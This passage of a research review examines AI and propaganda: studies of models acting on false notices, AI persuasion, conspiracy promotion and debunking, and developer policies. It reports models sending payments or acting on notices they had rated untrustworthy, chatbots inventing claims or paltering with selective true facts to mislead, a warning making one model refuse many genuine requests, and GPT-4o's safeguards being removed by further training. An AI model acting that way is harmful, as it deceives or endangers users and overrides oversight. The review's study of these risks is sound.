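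Some of the improvement could also come from models becoming more suspicious. Given 100 false texts and 100 true ones, a model that flags 60 of the false texts and 10 of the true ones has an F1 of 0.71. If it becomes more suspicious and flags 80 false and 24 true texts, its F1 rises to 0.78, although d′, the signal-detection measure of skill, stays at about 1.5. That rise in F1 is roughly the size of the average improvement in English, so F1 alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

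The list of aims creates another problem for political articles. The annotators looked for malicious intent only in articles they had already judged to be disinformation, whereas the model looks for intent first and then uses it as evidence. An accurate report about corruption in a ministry may well reduce trust in a public institution, and a model working through this list could treat that as a reason to call the report false. The reminder from the playbook study would be a sensible addition to this prompt.

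### Acting on notices a model distrusts

The gains with the playbook and MALINT all came from prompts and concerned what a model says about a text. Kanaan and colleagues tested what models do after reading one. They wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations. Seventy-nine were recognisable scams that asked for payments or login details, and 117 gave false information about matters such as schedules, locations and procedures. Each false notice had a genuine counterpart from the same organisation.

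The model read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. Then the user asked the model to act on the notice, using simulated tools that could submit a form, send a payment, message contacts or add an event to a calendar. An action counted as harmful only if the model used the tool with all the details needed to cause the loss.

The table shows how often five models carried out harmful and genuine requests. A "distrusted" notice is one the model had rated 3 or lower.

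| Model | Harmful, no rating asked | Harmful, rating asked first | Harmful, distrusted notices | Harmful, with warning | Genuine, no warning | Genuine, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
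| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The five models acted on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Gemini, the most recent, refused every payment and login scam. But it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at an average of only 1.7 out of 7.

Asking the models to rate a message before acting on it made them safer. When Kanaan and colleagues left out this request, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Ordinary users don't ask for such a rating, so a test that includes the request makes a model look safer than it would be in use.

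Some of these actions were arguably not failures. The user had explicitly asked for them, and a model can't tell whether a fictional university has really moved an exam. The researchers also didn't distinguish between a model that acted silently and one that acted but warned the user. An assistant does little harm if it says a notice looks dubious and then adds the date to a calendar, but a lot if it sends money.

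Two further experiments help explain the behaviour. In one, the user forwarded the message with the necessary details and left the assistant to decide what to do. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and for distrusted notices they fell from 67% to 27%. Genuine actions fell about as much, so the models were mostly following the user's instruction, whatever they thought of the notice. In the other experiment, the researchers added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam. This lowered the average credibility rating by almost a point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

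The same split could affect narratives. A user who asks for an essay on how NATO forced Russia to invade gives the model both an instruction and a false premise. The model may identify the premise as propaganda when asked about it but still write the essay, as in Raza and colleagues' flat-earth example. Kanaan and colleagues tested tool use, not essays, so the size of the problem for narratives is unknown.

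### What a warning costs

The simplest defence in the study was a 44-word warning that urgent deadlines, account checks and demands for fees are common in fraud, and that the model should verify such claims through an official channel before acting. Compared with an unrelated message of similar length to the study's prebunks, the warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models and hardly changed them in the fifth, Qwen.

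With the warning, Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. If every action the model doesn't take counts as a rejection, the signal-detection formula can separate skill from caution. Gemini's d′, the measure of skill, fell from 1.78 to 1.43, so the warning made it much more cautious and, if anything, slightly worse at choosing which requests to reject. The d′ scores for Llama and both Gemma models also fell, although the Gemma figures depend on very few rejected genuine requests. The warning improved the models' credibility ratings more than their actions, as the ratings became better at separating false notices from genuine ones.

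Part of the loss may come from the experiment's design. The warning included advice to verify a notice, but none of the model's four tools could do that, so following the advice meant turning down genuine requests as well. An assistant with web search might turn down fewer of them.

Kanaan and colleagues also tried prebunks, which added examples of misleading messages and their refutations to a warning. The prebunks did no better than the plain warning in any model, even when the examples had the same form as the false notices, and they did worse in Llama.

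A smaller, earlier experiment with 20 notices gave a more hopeful result for one model. It used one example, a false demand to reconfirm a voter registration, and named the techniques as procedural confusion and manufactured urgency. Gemma-2-27B's harmful actions fell from 77% to 23% with the example, compared with 44% with a plain warning, and it still carried out 90% of genuine requests. But the example worked no better than the warning in the smaller Gemma model, and worse than the warning in Llama. Examples that name a technique may therefore help some models but not others.

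### Training the action itself

Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to refuse 249 false notices and to take the action requested in 249 genuine ones. They trained a control group of models for just as long on genuine notices only. The researchers repeated each kind of training three times and tested the models on 203 genuine requests and 204 real attacks adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages.

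| Model and test | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: control | Harmful: trained | Genuine: untrained | Genuine: control | Genuine: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating asked first | 78% | 97% | 27% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama, no rating asked | 92% | 98% | 71% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma, rating asked first | 87% | 99% | 16% | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| Gemma, no rating asked | 94% | 99% | 44% | 98% | 100% | 99% |

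When the test began with a rating, training worked much better than the warning had. Llama's harmful actions fell from 78% to 27%, while it still carried out 97% of genuine requests. Its d′ rose from 1.2 to 2.4, and Gemma's rose from 0.8 to 2.0. Gemma became safer but also refused more genuine requests.

The protection was weaker when nobody asked for a rating, which is the normal situation for an assistant. Without that question, Llama carried out 71% of harmful requests, and its three training runs varied too much to rule out that training had no effect. It is odd that the benefit depended on a rating question, because none of the training examples contained one. The question may lead the model to describe the notice as suspicious, making its learned refusal more likely.

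Models in the control group, which were trained only on genuine requests, carried out nearly all the harmful requests, more than they had before any training. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own routine tasks could therefore unknowingly make it easier to deceive.

The pairs may also have made the task too easy. In the one pair the researchers publish in full, the false notice says that a university has closed and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m. The genuine notice invites students to register for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by their urgency, without checking whether either is true. Real universities also send urgent messages about financial aid, and a model that had learned this shortcut would ignore them. The real attacks in the test came from different sources than the training notices, which makes the result more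 convincing, but a model wrote their genuine counterparts in the same way.

Adding a prebunk to the trained models reduced harmful actions further, to 13% in Llama and 7% in Gemma. But the share of genuine requests they carried out dropped to 76% and 72%, and Kanaan and colleagues advise against the combination.

This training taught the models to refuse, and they learned to answer all 249 false notices in the same way, saying that the message shows signs of being false or a scam and that the user should verify it through an official channel. That reply suits a demand for money but not a question about a war. Researchers could test whether training also leads models to act on their judgement of narratives. They could fine-tune a model on varied explanations, then ask it for essays, summaries and social media posts that take the narrative for granted, without first asking it to assess the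 narrative.

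## How AI persuades people, and what explanations do for them

When a model writes propaganda on request or repeats it by accident, the harm depends on whether people believe it. In experiments with more than 100,000 people, conversations with AI changed political opinions, often by around ten points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot can use the same ability to persuade people to believe a false story or to stop believing one.

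### What made chatbots persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults each chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

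The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
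| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers built the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%.

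The instruction to use facts did best of the eight the researchers tried. Two well-known psychological methods did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One was moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and its estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4. At 0.30 points each, the additional claims would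 account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim, while the most persuasive combination produced between six and seven. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to provide facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

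One month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original change.

### Voters and campaign adverts

*Nature* published a companion study by Lin, Czarnek and others the same month. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked with a chatbot that advocated for one of the candidates. The chatbot was told to be respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

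*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

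Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the ones arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Nobody had asked for misinformation, but David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing others. If so, deleting a known falsehood from a model wouldn't stop it from making up another.

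*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a Yale study, compared seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It tested them with 19,145 people on two issues, a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. In the first experiment, chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert in an earlier experiment.

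This doesn't show that AI argues better than the people who write adverts, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words and could answer objections. Conversation itself gives an advantage. In the *Science* study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The Yale results also make the role of facts less clear, because the instruction to use them, copied from the *Science* study, had no overall benefit. It cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 and GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each gained about three points, though these gains are uncertain. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least.

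Chen and colleagues also found that people's opinions did not change more in conversations that included more sources and numbers. Opinions changed much more when the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may suggest an action once someone already seems to agree.

### Expert humans and slowed-down AI

The clearest evidence that volume matters comes from a contest between AI and human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

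The researchers then made the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait around 92 seconds before sending each, as the debaters did. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction changed the speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the persuasive effect.

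Accuracy mattered much less to the listeners. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. We can't expect users to filter out a chatbot's false claims during a conversation, so the model has to avoid making them.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

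### When people have to act

Information seems to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

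Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising them by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points. Across 15 versions of the first experiment, effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated, though that is too few versions to measure a correlation precisely.

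Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A propagandist who wants to mobilise sympathisers may therefore not need many new facts.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello and others showed that short conversations with GPT-4 could lower belief in established conspiracy theories, which is the best-known protective use of AI persuasion. A model can draw on decades of evidence about the moon landing, but it has little evidence to use in the days after a new event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues therefore tested the method just after two American shootings in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026).

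The first experiment took place after the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024, and the second after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses covered 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held a conspiratorial view of the event and described that view in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to at least five rounds of conversation with Google's Gemini, which was instructed to argue against their view with evidence. A quarter read a list of 15 facts, and the remaining quarter debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

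Compared with the pet debate, the conversation lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points out of 100 after the attempt on Trump and by 7.5 after Kirk's death. These drops were 5.6 and 6.5 points larger than those from the list of facts, which therefore lowered belief by little more than one point relative to the pet debate. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, Gemini relied less on evidence than chatbots do with older theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources.

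The list's weak result matters for contextualisation, because a chatbot's answer to a single question is more like a list than a long conversation. But a single text can persuade people. Going by the reported differences, the 200-word messages in the *Science* study changed policy opinions by about 7 points. People may hold on to a suspicion they have just put into words more firmly than to an opinion on a policy.

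Evidence that the benefit carries over to later events is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, a Secret Service agent spotted another gunman hiding at his golf course. Among 270 believers in a new survey, those who had talked with Gemini about the first attempt had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. The Kirk conversations seemed to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but the effect shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

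These experiments also don't show whether the conversations made people better at judging conspiracy theories. Gemini always argued against the theory, and a persuasive enough chatbot might talk people out of believing in a conspiracy that really happened. Costello and colleagues say they hope the method would fail in such cases, but they had none to test.

In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk hadn't been murdered. He died after the model's release, so its training data couldn't have covered his death. The study doesn't report what these people came to believe, and excluding them didn't materially change the immediate results. But the error shows how a model that lacks relevant knowledge can misinform people when it corrects them. A model that has unlearned part of a war's history could likewise contradict a user who has the facts right.

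### Prebunks written by AI

AI can also help people before they see a false story. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) describes an experiment before the 2024 American election with five common myths, such as widespread voter fraud. The researchers gave a language model a persuasive article endorsing one of the myths, along with the US government cybersecurity agency's answers to common questions. The model used these to write an article meant to protect readers against the myth.

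The AI-written prebunks reduced belief in the rumours and increased confidence in accurate facts about elections, and both effects lasted at least a week. The increase in confidence suggests that the prebunks did more than make people suspicious. The researchers could also compare human-reviewed prebunks with fully automated ones.

With this method, a developer or an election office can respond to a new rumour without waiting for a specialist to write every text. The method relies on the model's ability to read the rumour and explain what is wrong with it, and suppression could weaken that ability.

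### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against it. An AI fact-checker with web search rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

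The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. The instructions allowed the model to lie in every row except the third. The last two columns cover only the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | Tried to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% | 26.5% |
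| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |

The standard GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs about as much when it promoted a theory as when it argued against it. Its safeguards made no visible difference, since it complied as readily as the version without them. In the first two experiments, people also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. Their trust in AI rose slightly more after the chatbot misled them than after it corrected them. Participants had chosen theories they found plausible, so they may simply have found a chatbot that agreed with them more pleasant to talk to.

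Large changes were more often towards the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it promoted the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard version.

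The remaining effect is the most relevant to political narratives. The model could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, which researchers call paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three GPT-4o experiments. A model could promote the NATO narrative in the same way, with true statements about enlargement and Russian objections. A rule that every claim must be accurate would not prevent this. The model also has to account for what its facts together lead a reader to conclude.

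Explanations reversed the rise in belief. In the first experiment, misled participants had a second conversation in which they learned what had happened and saw the false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The researchers gave these corrections right away, so the result is weak evidence about people who have believed a false story for months.

### What deleting a narrative would leave

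The *Science* study tested models on 707 issues, with arguments from both left and right. If someone can get a model to gather facts for almost any conclusion, making it forget one narrative won't hinder them much. Teaching the model to name manipulation techniques wouldn't remove this ability either, because an answer made of selected facts may contain no obvious trick. Such training also doesn't seem to help propagandists much, since psychological techniques were often less persuasive than facts, and the misinformation playbook made false claims only slightly more believable.

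The Yale and petition results weaken one step in this argument because they suggest that facts aren't always what persuades people. But they don't identify a particular story or technique that a developer could usefully delete. In the petition experiment, all eight strategies raised the signing rate, and the most and least effective differed by only 7.5 percentage points.

Deletion is more likely to work when a propagandist needs a particular story rather than just any persuasive essay. A government that wants to avoid blame for an invasion needs a story that blames somebody else, and it may need thousands of consistent versions in several languages. A model that has unlearned the narrative might get it wrong, as Gemma did when it invented a history for the Taiwan story.

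However, the propagandist can summarise the narrative in the prompt, which also got around filtering in O'Brien's biology experiments. The model then only has to find facts that support the narrative, which is what these models do best. To find out how much deletion helps, researchers could ask an original and an unlearned model to persuade people of the same narrative, with and without a summary in the prompt, and compare how far opinions move.

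The most effective safeguard in the conspiracy experiments almost certainly depended on the model knowing about the theories. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims were false.

This protects people only while the developer controls the model. The researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards by training it further, and anyone can do the same to an open-weight model. A small open-weight model can also become about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, as Llama did with a reward model. Neither deleting a narrative nor teaching the model to explain it offers much protection against someone who has the weights.

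### Readers who had not heard the story

An explanation could introduce a false story to someone who had never heard it. The experiments on debunking conversations can't measure this risk, because every participant already believed a theory or had one in mind. The election study used myths that were already common.

The climate experiment by Maertens and colleagues comes closer, since a warning about a misleading petition left people with a more accurate view of the scientific consensus. But everyone in that experiment saw the petition, so the results don't show how the warning would affect someone who would otherwise never have come across the petition.

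In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After it argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and didn't rise significantly with Gemini. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. But a post against a theory can bring it to new readers, and the experiment didn't test how those readers would react.

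How much this matters depends on how many users already know the narrative. Suppose an explanation lowers belief by 7 points among users who have heard it, roughly as the conversations about the shootings did, and raises belief by 2 points among those who haven't. The explanation would then lower average belief if more than 22% of users had heard the narrative. The 2-point figure is invented. Measuring it directly would require giving people who don't know a narrative either a plain answer about the war or one that explains the narrative, then asking about their beliefs some weeks later.

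A chatbot can avoid much of the risk because it sees the question first. If a user asks why NATO forced Russia to invade, the narrative is already in the conversation, so the answer should address it. If a user only asks when the invasion began, the chatbot can just give the date.

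## Contested narratives and who decides

Somebody has to decide that a narrative is wrong before a developer can delete it or train a model to explain what is wrong with it. That is easy for the claim that vaccines cause autism, but much harder for the claim that NATO's expansion caused the war in Ukraine, because serious scholars defend a version of it.

### When the choice is wrong

Professionals who label disinformation make mistakes. In 2018, EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service that catalogues pro-Kremlin stories, listed articles from three Dutch news outlets as disinformation. It removed the articles from its list after the outlets took legal action. In February 2021, Facebook began deleting posts claiming that the virus that causes COVID-19 was man-made. It reversed the policy in May as scientists and the US government took the possibility of a laboratory origin more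 seriously.

People could object to both mistakes because the Dutch outlets could find their articles in a public database and Facebook had announced its rule. When a developer filters out a narrative or makes a model unlearn it, the public can't see what was removed unless the developer publishes a list. Users have no reason to suspect that anything is missing from the answers they get.

If the developer instead trains the model to put the narrative in context, the user sees both the narrative and the model's verdict on it, and can ask for the evidence or look elsewhere. Many users won't, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that people hardly notice false claims in a conversation. Seeing the verdict probably helps journalists and researchers more, since they can collect a model's answers and publish the errors.

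### Is a biased explanation worse than silence?

A model that omits a narrative doesn't persuade anyone to accept or reject it, but one that explains it badly can mislead people and may give millions of them the same bad explanation.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues allow a rough comparison with silence. Suppose the developer misjudges a share p of narratives, a correct explanation moves people a points towards the truth, and a wrong one moves them b points away from it:

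average gain = (1 − p)a − pb

The gain is positive as long as p is below a / (a + b). With the effects of the standard GPT-4o (a = 12.9 and b = 11.9), that threshold is 52%, so on this measure explaining does better than silence unless the developer is wrong more than about half the time. A single answer persuades less than a long conversation, but the threshold stays the same if both effects shrink in proportion.

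The average doesn't reflect two problems. A popular chatbot repeats its mistake in every conversation on the topic, whereas different newspapers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The mistakes will also cluster in contested narratives, where a developer might well be wrong half the time. This is a good reason to give a firm verdict only when the evidence is strong, and otherwise to describe the dispute.

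### What the NATO dispute is about

Fact-checkers object to several claims in the NATO narrative, most of all the conclusion that Russia had no choice. They also dispute the claim that the alliance had encircled Russia, as only about 6% of Russia's land border touched a NATO country before Finland joined. They further dispute that NATO broke a promise not to expand. Western officials did raise the idea with Soviet leaders in 1990, but no treaty contains such a promise.

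The best-known scholar on the other side is John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. In *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (2014), he argued that great powers don't tolerate a rival alliance on their borders, and that NATO ignored clear Russian warnings when it declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day join. He also blamed the EU's expansion and Western support for democracy in Ukraine. After the 2022 invasion, he added that the United States and its allies had been arming and training Ukrainian forces, which made the country a NATO member in all but name. Some American officials had seen the danger, including William Burns, then ambassador to Moscow and later head of the CIA, who warned in 2008 that Ukrainian membership was the brightest of red lines for Russia's elite, not only for Putin.

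Robert Person and Michael McFaul reply in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022) that Russia's relations with NATO improved and worsened for reasons mostly unrelated to its enlargement. They think Putin feared a successful democracy in Ukraine, which Russians might have wanted to copy. Other critics point to Putin's claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, which suggests he would have wanted control of Ukraine even without NATO enlargement. Mearsheimer answers that no prewar evidence shows Putin planned to annex all of Ukraine, and that the invading army was far too small to do so.

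But Mearsheimer also said in June 2022 that Putin started the war and is responsible for how Russia has fought it. His argument is about what led to the decision, and the propaganda version uses it to excuse the decision. An answer can be fair to him and to the fact-checkers if it keeps these apart:

> The word "forced" implies that somebody else made Russia's decision to invade, which is how the Russian government uses the argument. Whether NATO helped cause the war is a separate question. John Mearsheimer argues that the West provoked the war by drawing Ukraine into its camp despite years of Russian warnings, though he says Putin started it. Other scholars think Putin wanted to control Ukraine or feared its democracy, and they note that NATO had set no date for Ukraine to join. They still disagree about how much NATO's enlargement mattered.

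Unlearning is too imprecise to make this distinction. Makovska and Fletcher took their definition of the narrative from fact-checking and monitoring sources, and that definition could have placed a sympathetic summary of Mearsheimer in the forget set.

### Testing whether an answer is fair

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a way to measure fairness. Researchers survey people on each side of an issue and ask whether an answer represents their view fairly, even if it represents other views too. They then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides reach at once. For two sides with approval rates A₁ and A₂, the score of an answer is

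score = min(A₁, A₂)

Suppose 85% of people who blame NATO and 40% of people who blame Russia call one answer fair, while 65% and 60% call a second answer fair. If answers are ranked by their lowest approval from either side, the second wins, 60% to 40%. But the result depends on who counts as a side. A survey of American academics would produce a different winner from a survey of Ukrainians and Russians.

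The method would work badly for vaccines and autism, because an answer could score well by making the evidence look evenly divided. The scare began with a 1998 paper on 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found no increase in autism among those given the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A fair answer would say that vaccines don't cause autism, then explain where the claim came from and why it persuades worried parents. The Center for Human-Compatible AI offers its method as a default when there is no more specific knowledge, and there is plenty of specific knowledge about vaccines and autism.

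Raza and colleagues would limit immunisation data to discredited claims that a broad consensus holds to be false, and require extra human oversight for contested claims. But someone still has to decide whose consensus counts, even for settled falsehoods. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although the research had not changed. A developer that took its list of falsehoods from official websites would have had to drop the claim that vaccines cause autism.

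### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, opposes omission. The October 2025 version lists hiding relevant facts, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as ways of steering a user. In one example, a question about Tiananmen Square, a model violates the spec if it refuses to answer or if it gives a pleasant description of the square's monuments and national celebrations without mentioning the 1989 massacre.

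On disputed subjects, OpenAI wants the model to give the strongest arguments for each significant view, with space in proportion to how widely the view is accepted and the evidence for it. On factual questions, the model should favour the position with the best scientific support. It may say that a theory has no evidence, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user. These rules support answering questions about vaccines with context, but not trying to talk someone out of a belief uninvited. The model may argue against a user's opinion when the user asks it to.

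OpenAI also lets people ask for one side of an argument. In its example, the model writes a case for Stalin as a good leader but begins by noting that his regime killed millions. The model would presumably handle a request for an essay blaming NATO similarly. OpenAI separately commits not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, which would rule out producing thousands of such essays for a propaganda campaign.

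The protection against omission has gaps. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and "No topic is off limits" is in the lowest rank, which context alone can override. When OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country, it must not override any higher-ranking rule except to comply with the law, and it promises to disclose significant changes of this kind. A business that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model can also instruct it to take one side, and OpenAI acknowledges that the business's users may not know.

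OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", such as the premise in the question of why NATO forced Russia to invade. OpenAI announced a larger revision, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged.

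Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", so a refusal needs a justification too. It asks Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree and to avoid volunteering opinions on divisive issues, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Claude may influence people through evidence and sound argument, but must not exploit psychological weaknesses. Askell and colleagues also worry that a model that talks to so many people could affect society far more than one person with the same views.

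Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its goal of "political even-handedness", which includes treating competing views with equal depth, as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Equal depth is a reasonable aim for the NATO dispute, but it would mislead people about vaccines and autism.

Writing rules for a model also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

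The rules also don't settle who should write them. An essay in Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to issue a "constitution" at all. OpenAI has sought public input and reports that people agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked answers by applying the Spec. That is modest support for the rules, because the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, and OpenAI concedes that its rule on presenting any point of the opinion spectrum can be interpreted in many ways.

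### Google DeepMind and European law

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. Since September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so probably cause severe harm. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. The threshold is based on how persuasive a model is, regardless of the narrative, so it doesn't help developers decide whether to delete a narrative or explain it.

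Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that repeats the NATO narrative by mistake would almost certainly fall outside the ban, since it uses no such technique and the harm to any one user is hard to show.

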